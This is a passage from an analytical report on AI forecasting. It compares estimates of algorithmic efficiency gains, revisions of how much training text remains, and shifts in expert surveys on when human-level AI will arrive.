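Most of the missing gain appeared only when they compared models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM. To reach an easy performance target, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern Transformer, and for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computation typical of notable models in 2023:

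352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors, which grow with computation, together account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Growth over 2012–2023 comes to a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with about 2.8 for Ho and colleagues. The yearly rates are easier to compare than the totals, because Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers a shorter period.

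The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the curves have to extend across about five orders of magnitude of computation. A better-tuned LSTM could also have narrowed the gap. Still, the experiments show how one invention can look like continuous progress. Developers adopted the Transformer once, and its advantage over the LSTM grew as they trained larger models.

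A formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the problem explicit. Analysts usually assume that capability equals algorithm quality times training computation, C = A × T, and estimate A by dividing C by T. Suppose instead that good algorithms help only when there is enough computation to use them, as in the extreme case

C = min(A, T) × T

As long as T is below A, dividing C by T gives T. When computation grows, the analyst therefore measures rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody has improved an algorithm.

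The measured rate also depends on which older design serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models, all using the same efficient variant of the Transformer. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over those stays at twofold.

Models like Cotra's multiply algorithmic efficiency by physical computation as if the two were independent. This causes little error while computation grows as fast as it did in the years used for the estimate. If the growth of computation slows, part of the measured algorithmic progress will slow with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the more hopeful possibility that developers found algorithms that favor large models because they were planning large models, and might have found others if computation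 had been scarce.

The bias is smaller over short periods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model using the old algorithms would take 10 × 10^25, so the measured gain is about 3.3. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, matching them using the old ones takes 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. Davidson thinks companies measure progress every few months, which would leave little room for bias. Comparing an LSTM with a model from a decade later leaves much more room.

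Experiments with small models show slower efficiency gains, as one would expect if the largest gains need scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. On a set of fairly easy tests, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used records from a public contest in which entrants train a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as fast as possible. From 2019 to 2026, the number of operations needed to reach a fixed loss fell by a factor of 1.6 a year. Better data would raise this factor to about 2.2.

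For models of about 10^18 FLOP, Gundlach's earlier experiments imply a 2.85-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2023, or a factor of 1.3 a year, which matches Cotra's rate. This figure excludes gains from better data. The contest records show a 6.8-fold gain over the same four years. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that contestants tuned their methods to the contest.

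### Better data and post-training

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better data as well as better algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments, better datasets alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better training recipes alone by a factor of 3.7. Upgrading both cut it by a factor of about 15, not the 44 expected if the gains multiplied. Patel and Han warn that careful data filtering probably helps small models most, and that tests on small models can't show the value of some of the best-known advances in model design, which matter because they made huge training runs possible.

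Data can also make a model seem to have required less computation than it did. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Analysts usually count only the computation for the small model, so part of the measured gain comes from computation already used for the large one.

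The biggest change in what researchers count is post-training, the further training a language model receives after learning to predict text, which Ho and colleagues excluded. Since 2024, developers have used post-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the resulting improvement as comparable to that from the Transformer on some benchmarks. For early reasoning models, the improvement matched the effect of about a tenfold increase in training computation, although these models also cost more to run.

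Estimates are higher when they include post-training. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year at a fixed performance level, and his overall guess was 6.3. A second paper from Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combined many tests into a single capability scale to compare models that had never been run on the same test. Its main method gave 6 times a year, with intervals from 2 to 50 across families of models, and two other methods gave 10 and 20.

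Aaron Scher estimated even faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. For each level on a capability index, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes implied that the computation needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 60 each year, and the median slope implied a factor of 16.

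Lines through so few models can be very misleading. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, gives an example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho also points out that developers publish too little about the computation they use for post-training for anyone to establish a trend.

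Ho's own best guess was that efficiency grew tenfold a year for all kinds of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He doubted that algorithms alone could explain such a rate. It would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Yet the two designs are not very different. Ho credited a mix of better data and methods that work best at large scale. A simpler comparison supports a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Progress on that exam among OpenAI's models without reasoning implies efficiency gains of 2 to 5 times a year.

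Several estimates cluster around 3, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8 months from Ho and colleagues, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei and 7.5 months from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure is for the cost of running a finished model, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Developers can lower that cost by training a small model for longer, which makes training less efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nevertheless pools the training and running estimates because they agree, though it notes that the estimate for running costs relies on two benchmarks and a small sample of open models.

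### Which ranges missed

The next table compares the newer estimates with the forecasters' ranges. A range marked "too low" lies entirely below the estimate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Both tournament ranges | Direct Approach, 0.21–0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small models, recipes and data | 1.57 | contain it | slightly too high |
| Gundlach and colleagues | larger models, mostly design | 2.1 | too low | contains it |
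| Gundlach | small models, recipes and data | 2.2 | too low | contains it |
| *The Price of Progress* | cost of running a model | 3 | too low | contains it |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | general capability, some post-training | 6 | too low | too low |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | all training | 10 | too low | too low |
| MIRI | general capability, some post-training | 16–60 | too low | too low |

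Cotra's input covered the largest models and every method that could reduce the compute needed to train a transformative one. The fairest comparison is therefore with estimates for large models that include data and post-training, and by that comparison 1.3 is far too low. The tournament's ranges fit only the slowest of the newer estimates. That estimate is also one of the closest to the tournament's question, because it measures small models on easy tests.

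The Direct Approach is harder to judge. Epoch described its input as the yearly improvement in "language and vision algorithms", and its range has held up for that quantity. The range is too low only when the estimate includes post-training, which the data available in 2023 barely covered. But a model of when AI will match human experts needs to include post-training, so the input was too low for its purpose.

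Epoch now treats growth in algorithmic efficiency as much less certain than it did in the Direct Approach. The top of the Direct Approach range was less than three times the bottom, while the top of Ho's range in 2026 was 25 times the bottom. Epoch's *Trends in AI*, a summary page updated in November 2026, gives growth rates for training computation and chip performance but none for algorithmic efficiency.

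## How did estimates of the remaining training text change?

Larger training runs need more text. Developers measure text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words that average about 0.8 English words each. In October 2022, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that about 11 trillion tokens of high-quality text existed and that developers would use all of it by around 2024. In June 2024, they raised the estimate to 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to about 2028. The new figure is far above the top of the old range, although part of the increase comes from counting the same text more than once.

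### The 2022 estimate

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected the stock of text and the size of the largest training dataset, both measured in words, to find the year when the two would be equal. They defined high-quality text as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, scrutiny by Wikipedia's editors or upvotes on Reddit.

To estimate how much of it existed, they examined three collections used to train language models. About half of the text in these collections was scraped web content, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers and code. They estimated that the world had 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words of digitized books, 0.6 to 1 trillion words of papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words of public code. They assumed that these three sources made up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, and divided their total by that share to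 estimate the whole stock. For example, if the three sources came to 3.6 trillion words and made up 40%, the whole stock would be 9 trillion words, which was their central estimate. Their 90% range was 4.6 to 17 trillion.

This method estimated the amount of high-quality web text indirectly, on the assumption that developers would keep mixing in books, papers and code in the same proportions. The supply of those three therefore limited how much web text could count as high-quality.

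They projected demand in two ways. The first extended the historical trend, in which the largest datasets doubled every 15.8 months (90% range 11.2 to 20.9) and had reached about 2 trillion words. The second started from forecasts of computation. According to a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its model Chinchilla, the best use of a larger computing budget is to enlarge the model and the dataset together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The text needed then grows with the square root of computation, so a run with 100 times the computation needs ten times the text.

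The exhaustion date follows from the gap between stock and demand and the speed at which it closes:

years left ≈ log(stock / largest dataset) / log(dataset growth / stock growth)

The stock was 4.5 times the largest dataset. Datasets grew by a factor of about 1.69 a year and the stock by about 1.045, so by the formula the text would run out 3.1 years after October 2022, around the end of 2025. The paper's simulations gave earlier dates, with a median of mid-2024 and a 90% range from mid-2023 to late 2025 for the historical trend. The simulations fit a trend that had already passed 2 trillion words in the first half of 2021. The projection based on computation gave a median of early 2024 and a range from early 2023 to early 2025.

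The formula also shows how little a larger stock helps when demand grows exponentially. Doubling the stock delays exhaustion by only about 17 months.

Villalobos and colleagues made a separate estimate for all text, a category they called low-quality. They combined five methods, based on figures ranging from the size of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) to the number of words that people speak or write within reach of a digital device. Their 90% range was 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion words, but they put little trust in the upper end. The median date at which this text would run out was 2032 or 2040, depending on the demand projection.

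Some teams in the 2022 tournament used similar reasoning to forecast low spending. The team that expected a shortage of text to keep models small put the limit at about 100 billion parameters, according to Hadshar. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size needs 2 trillion tokens, slightly less than the largest dataset already in use. Another team thought that text-based systems might be "hitting a wall" but doubted that this would last, since video and other data could still expand.

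### The 2024 estimate

For the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, started with the web and first estimated how many pages Google's search index contains. If a word appears on one page in a thousand, for instance, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They made this calculation for 100 words, using word frequencies from a large sample of cleaned web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. By comparison, Common Crawl has 75 billion distinct addresses.

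The page count is rough. For the same words, Google's programming interface reported about twice as many results as its ordinary search page. The method also depends on the share of the web that is in English. That share is 45% in Common Crawl, but another group put it at only about 20% for the web. Using the lower share would multiply the estimate by at most 2.25.

They then converted pages to tokens, removed text too poor for training, and allowed for models to read the remainder several times:

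effective stock = pages × tokens per page × usable share × value of repetition

The estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is about 1,200 effective tokens per page across 250 billion pages.

The demand estimate again combined the historical trend with a projection based on computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of *D* tokens requires about 0.3 × *D*² operations. This rule of thumb gives 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP for 300 trillion tokens, reasonably close to the paper's figure of 5 × 10^28. The paper projected a training run of that size in 2028. Its 80% range for when the stock would be fully used was 2026 to 2032.

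The 2028 date assumes that developers train models at the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters for the computation they use. Many developers instead "overtrain", meaning they train a smaller model on more text because a small model is cheaper to run. With fixed computation, raising the ratio by a factor of *k* requires √*k* times as much text. Meta, a major developer, had already abandoned the optimal ratio with Llama 3-70B, from April 2024. That model had about ten times the optimal ratio, so it used roughly three times as much text as an optimal model with the same computation. Developers would use the whole stock by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

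Progress would not stop as soon as developers reached the limit. They could train larger models on the same dataset, gaining the equivalent of up to 100 times more computation before performance leveled off.

The table converts the 2022 figures to tokens at 0.8 words each. The dates for 2022 cover both demand projections.

| Estimate | Stock, trillion tokens | 90% range, trillion tokens | Median date of full use | Range for the date |
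|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 11 | 6–21 | 2024 | 2023–2025 (90%) |
| 2022, all text | 930 | 86–89,000 | 2032 or 2040 | 2028–2048 (90%) |
| 2024, effective stock | 300 | 100–1,000 | 2028 | 2026–2032 (80%) |

### Filtered web text

Villalobos and colleagues attribute a fivefold increase in the stock to evidence that developers don't need so many books and papers. That evidence came from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, by Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023). They took English pages from Common Crawl, discarded spam and menus, and removed duplicates much more strictly than earlier projects had. Only about a tenth of the documents remained, but these contained 5 trillion tokens. Penedo's team left out Wikipedia and other standard high-quality sources because they expected developers to combine RefinedWeb with curated collections.

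In one comparison, they trained models with about a billion parameters on different datasets and averaged their scores on six tasks. The model trained on RefinedWeb scored 56.2%, and the one trained on The Pile, a popular curated collection, scored 53.4%. The one trained on unfiltered web text scored 52.7%, so cleaning the text raised the score by 3.5 percentage points. Larger models, with up to 7.5 billion parameters, matched OpenAI's GPT-3 series.

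Much of The Pile's disadvantage came from its duplicates. When Penedo and colleagues cleaned it with their own methods, its score rose to 55.2%, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap. The result supports the claim that carefully cleaned web text is as good as curated text more strongly than the claim that it is better. Web text only needs to be as good to be counted in the stock of training text.

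The experiments used small models and fairly simple tasks, and Patel and Han warned in discussing their own results that filtering may help small models most. But developers soon used the approach in larger runs. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the Falcon models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, 84% of them from the web.

RefinedWeb mattered because it removed the reason for a limit, though it did not itself contain more web text than the 2022 estimate had allowed for. If books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the estimated stock, 6 to 8 trillion tokens remained for the web and other sources. In the same year as RefinedWeb, the company Together.ai released RedPajama-Data-v2, an open dataset of 30 trillion tokens, which is more than the top of the 2022 range even without counting books.

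### Repeated text

Developers of large language models had usually trained a model on each piece of text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how repeating text affects performance. The largest had 8.7 billion parameters. One version of it was trained on 178 billion tokens once, and another on 44 billion tokens four times. The second version's loss was only 0.5% higher.

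They summarized the results in a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here *U* is the amount of distinct text, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R** is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes (*R* = 3) are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, so repeating the text is nearly as good as having four times as much of it. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.5 times as much, and endless repetition at most 16 times. The formula overestimates the value of many repeats, because some models got worse when they saw the same text too often.

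Villalobos and colleagues multiplied their estimate of the text stock by 2 to 5 to account for repetition, which is consistent with training on the same text about two to six times. The main uncertainty is whether this holds for larger models. Penedo and colleagues cited earlier research in which even a few duplicates could disproportionately harm a model with 175 billion parameters, 20 times as many as the largest model Muennighoff and colleagues tested. But Muennighoff and colleagues repeated their whole dataset, while the earlier work that advised against reuse repeated only parts of a dataset.

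Together, the two changes raise the estimate from 11 trillion tokens to between 110 and 280 trillion. The top of that range is slightly below the 2024 estimate of 300 trillion, but the factors are rounded and the 2024 estimate also used a new method.

### A miss or a new meaning of "usable"?

The 2024 range for the stock of text begins at 100 trillion tokens, nearly five times the top of the 2022 range for high-quality text. The ranges for the date when the text runs out do not overlap either. This appears to be a large miss by re-estimate.

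The adjustment for repetition is partly a change of definition. The 2022 paper defined the size of a dataset as the number of distinct words in it, whereas the 2024 stock includes a text again each time a model can usefully reread it. Dividing the 2024 central estimate of 300 trillion tokens by 2 to 5 to remove repetition leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, still three to seven times the top of the 2022 range. The central estimate would therefore have fallen outside that range even under the old definition. The 2024 range might have overlapped with it, because dividing the low end of 100 trillion by 5 gives 20 trillion, just inside the 2022 range.

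The fivefold increase from web text is harder to classify, but most of it is a miss. The forecast was about when developers would run short of text good enough to train on, and the 2022 assumption about the mix was wrong. The re-estimate corrected a mistaken belief about what models need, rather than just redefining "high-quality". One could still defend the 2022 figure by limiting "high-quality" to text that editors, reviewers or readers have approved, since nobody discovered a hidden supply of books.

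The 2022 estimates for all text held up better. Their range of 86 to 89,000 trillion tokens contains the whole 2024 range, but it is so wide that this is only weak evidence of accuracy. The mistake in 2022 was to draw a sharp line between a small stock of good text and a huge stock of poor text, when developers could turn a fair amount of the poor text into good text.

Villalobos and colleagues had seen this possibility. The limitations they listed in their 2022 paper included synthetic data, which AI systems generate, and better ways to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a summary of the paper, they called it "unrealistic" to assume that current trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency. Their 90% ranges covered uncertainty about the size of the stock and the growth of demand, but not the chance that their method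 would become obsolete. The high-quality range therefore could not serve as a real 90% belief in a larger model.

The team was much less concerned overall than the dates would suggest. After polling some of its members, it estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040.

### Training data since 2024

Demand grew at least as fast as the 2022 paper projected. Starting from 2.5 trillion tokens in October 2022, the historical trend leads to about 5.5 trillion by April 2024. Llama 3-70B used about 14 trillion, or roughly 200 tokens for each of its 70 billion parameters. This one dataset exceeded the paper's estimate of the entire high-quality stock almost exactly when forecast, but that estimate was too low.

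The largest datasets have kept growing, though developers disclose fewer of them. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on only 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nvidia's public datasets. Other developers' tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, so comparisons between datasets are only approximate.

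Reaching 300 trillion tokens in 2028 would require the largest dataset to roughly double every year from Llama 3's 14 trillion. Qwen3 kept to that pace, which would lead to about 85 trillion by late 2026. It is unknown whether the leading American companies are keeping to it, but the amount of computation they use is some evidence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10^27 calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would need about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the stock. OpenAI would have had to overtrain the model by a factor of about 27 to use all 300 trillion.

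The largest runs also seem to be slightly behind the 2024 projection. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computation as the largest at the time, or roughly fourfold growth a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-6 Astra, the largest run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 2029, a year later than the 2024 paper expected but well within its range of 2026 to 2032.

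Computation is also becoming less useful for estimating the demand for text, because developers now use much more of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. This requires problems and ways to check the answers, but very little new prose. Companies don't publish the share of computation they use for reinforcement learning, but if it were half for GPT-6 Astra, the optimal amount of text would fall from 58 to 41 trillion tokens.

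Synthetic data has gone from a speculative solution to the shortage of training text to an ordinary part of training data. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had experimented with generating large amounts of it but had reservations about relying on it. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that year that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. By 2025, Epoch AI expected synthetic data, together with images, video and other material, to make the shortage "surmountable". The training data for Motif 3 includes synthetic questions and answers alongside web pages.

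Villalobos and colleagues had predicted that companies would spend more on data if it became scarce relative to computation, and a market for custom data has now formed. Snorkel AI, which used to sell labeling tools, now sells finished datasets that combine experts' rules, real examples and controlled synthetic text. Its valuation tripled within a year to more than $3.5 billion, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The article also warns that models may deteriorate if developers repeatedly train them on unfiltered AI output, which is spreading across the web.

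Some researchers still expect data to be the main limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that the web grows roughly linearly while computation grows exponentially, and that good code, mathematics, medical data and non-English text are already scarce. A worldwide total doesn't show such shortages. Chinese, for example, accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

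## How far have experts' arrival dates moved between surveys?

Many forecasters use experts' opinions about when human-level AI will arrive as an input to their models or as a check on them. The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has conducted it four times since 2016. In 2022, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and fourteen months later that date had moved to 2047.

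A 13-year shift is too large to be sampling error, but the new date was well inside the range implied by the 2022 answers. The survey's forecast for mathematics was much worse. In December 2024, researchers expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

### How the survey works

AI Impacts invites people who recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors from two conferences. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could find from five conferences and a journal, about 20,000 people, and offered them $50 each. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about AI's dangers had little reason to respond more often than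 others.

The questionnaire describes human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

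AI Impacts also varies how respondents answer. Half get the "fixed-probabilities" framing and say in how many years the chance that the milestone is feasible will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the "fixed-years" framing and state the chance that it will be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gives three points on a curve of probability over time.

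To combine the answers, the researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then average the curves year by year:

pooled chance by year *t* = average of all respondents' chances by year *t*

The arrival date is the year in which the average of the experts' probabilities reaches 50%. If three experts put the chance by 2050 at 5%, 20% and 95%, the average is 40%, which is not close to any of their estimates. The curve of averages therefore reflects disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

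Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not work, because a few people answer "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years in 2023. Among people who said when full automation of labor would be 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years and the average was about 784,000 years.

### The four waves

The table shows the 50% dates from the first three waves. The dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and the respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

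| Wave | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which experts expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022. The wait shrank from 45 years to 37, about as much as expected given that six years had passed. By October 2023 it had fallen to 24 years. The date by which experts saw a 10% chance of AI doing every task moved less, from 2029 to 2027. For every occupation, the 10% date in 2023 was 2037.

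The fourth wave, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 with a subtitle describing advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

### Was the 13-year shift a miss?

The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 forecast moved the 50% date to 2047, which is well inside the 2022 forecast's 80% range, since that range would start in 2029. A straight line between the two 2022 points puts the chance for 2047 at about 33%, so the odds rose from about 1:2 to 1:1 between the surveys. That is the right response to evidence that is twice as likely if high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2047 as if it doesn't. Fourteen months of surprising progress could easily provide that much evidence.

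By this test, the shift was not a miss. But the test is weak because a new survey provides only another estimate, not the actual arrival date. For example, the 2022 forecast will have missed if the machines arrive before 2029.

Sampling error measures how far the pooled forecast might have moved if AI Impacts had heard from a different sample of the same population of researchers. Like the error range around the slope of a past trend, it describes only the uncertainty in an estimate. More respondents would reduce sampling error but wouldn't make the arrival date any more certain.

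A rough calculation shows the difference in size. If the same share of respondents answered the question about tasks in 2022 as in 2023, about 455 people did. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the 95% sampling error of the average is at most

1.96 × 0.5 / √455 ≈ 4.6 percentage points

The 2022 curve rises by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2029 and 2060, so the error in the date is at most about four years either way, giving a range of 2056 to 2064. The year 2047 is well outside that range. Grace and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a formal test on respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing. The test compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, the chance of a difference this large would have been about 1 in 10,000.

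The new date was outside the sampling error of the old one, so opinion among AI researchers differed between the two surveys. But the new date was still well within the old forecast's range.

Readers can easily mistake the 95% band around the pooled curve in the survey's charts for the spread of respondents' forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that this band shows only the sampling error of the average. A band containing 95% of the respondents' own curves would cover almost the entire chart. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of respondents instead. When he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

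### Sampling, framing and pooling

Since the difference wasn't chance, it came either from the way AI Impacts ran the survey or from a change in what researchers thought.

The most obvious change to the survey was that it drew on more conferences. If researchers at the added conferences were more optimistic about AI, the date would have moved without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences. These respondents' views were very similar to those of the full sample.

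Some groups also respond less often than others, which can bias the date in any one year. In 2023, women were about 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely. People who studied in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than those who studied in North America, so their lower response rate would make the survey's date too late. But to explain a 13-year shift, the pattern of responses would have had to change a lot between the two waves, and the response rate hardly moved.

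The framing of the question has a much larger effect on the dates. In 2023, the 50% date for every task was 17 years away for people given the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away for people given the fixed-years framing. The raw answers also contradict each other. The median answer was 20 years when people were asked when the chance would reach 50%, but only 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

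AI Impacts split the respondents evenly between the two framings in both waves, so the choice of framing can't have caused the shift. Even the slower framing gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both framings combined in 2022. But the framing effect is a good reason not to take any single date too literally, because an apparently trivial change in wording moves the date by more than the 13-year shift between the surveys.

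The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at more than 60 years in each of the first three waves. Respondents gave the later date for occupations, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The order of the questions may explain it. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date. Also, the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the question about tasks.

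Adamczewski used the 2023 answers to test how much the pooling method matters. The main alternative to averaging each year's probabilities is to take their median. In the example with chances of 5%, 20% and 95%, the median is 20%, half the average. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, so it usually gives a lower chance in the early years, a higher chance in the late years, and a narrower range.

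| Pooling method | Question | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Average | every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median | both, equally weighted | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski recalculated the published date for occupations, 2116, as 2110. Most of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from including the question about occupations. For either question alone, the two pooling methods give very similar 50% dates but different ranges. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

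He also found a fault in the curve fitting. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and some fitted curves barely reflected one of them. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More flexible curves matched every answer exactly but hardly changed the pooled forecast.

AI Impacts averaged gamma curves in both 2022 and 2023, so pooling doesn't explain the shift either. In 2022 the researchers replaced "never" with the latest year any other respondent had given, but in 2023 they replaced it with 100 million years. Both values are normally so distant that the curve for someone who answered "never" adds almost nothing to the pooled chance of arrival by mid-century.

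### A real change of mind

A real change of opinion is the best explanation for the shift, since the survey's methods have largely been ruled out. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two waves. Respondents' forecasts also moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years, and later for the other 11.

The size of the change is harder to explain, because the dates for the 32 individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, while the date when AI could do every task moved earlier by 13 years. Perhaps the new chatbots changed researchers' view of the whole field more than their view of particular problems. Dates far in the future also have more room to move, and where the probability curve is shallow, a small change in it can shift a date by many years.

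Another question in the survey suggests the later answer better matched what researchers saw in their own work. AI Impacts asked how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. Someone who has worked for five years and thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance should expect another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, fairly close to the 24-year wait for every task and far from the 93-year wait for every occupation. This projection assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

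Some of the shift between surveys may come from newcomers who already expected rapid progress when they joined the field, rather than from experts changing their minds. AI Impacts doesn't follow the same people from survey to survey. It invites people who published at the previous year's conferences, and many of them are new because the field is growing fast.

The dates for occupations are much noisier. The 50% date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2136 to 2164, then 48 years earlier, to 2116, in 2023. In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 curve, the pooled chance rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a percentage point a year, and takes another seven centuries to reach 80%. A sampling error of five points therefore shifts the 50% date by at least ten years. The first shift could be mostly noise, given how few people answered the question in the early waves.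 The second is less likely to be noise, because a drop that large would have a probability of about 1 in 200 if opinion had not changed.

### Milestones with a known outcome

Individual milestones test the respondents' foresight better because some have already been reached. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A task therefore became feasible no later than the date it was achieved, and possibly up to a year earlier.

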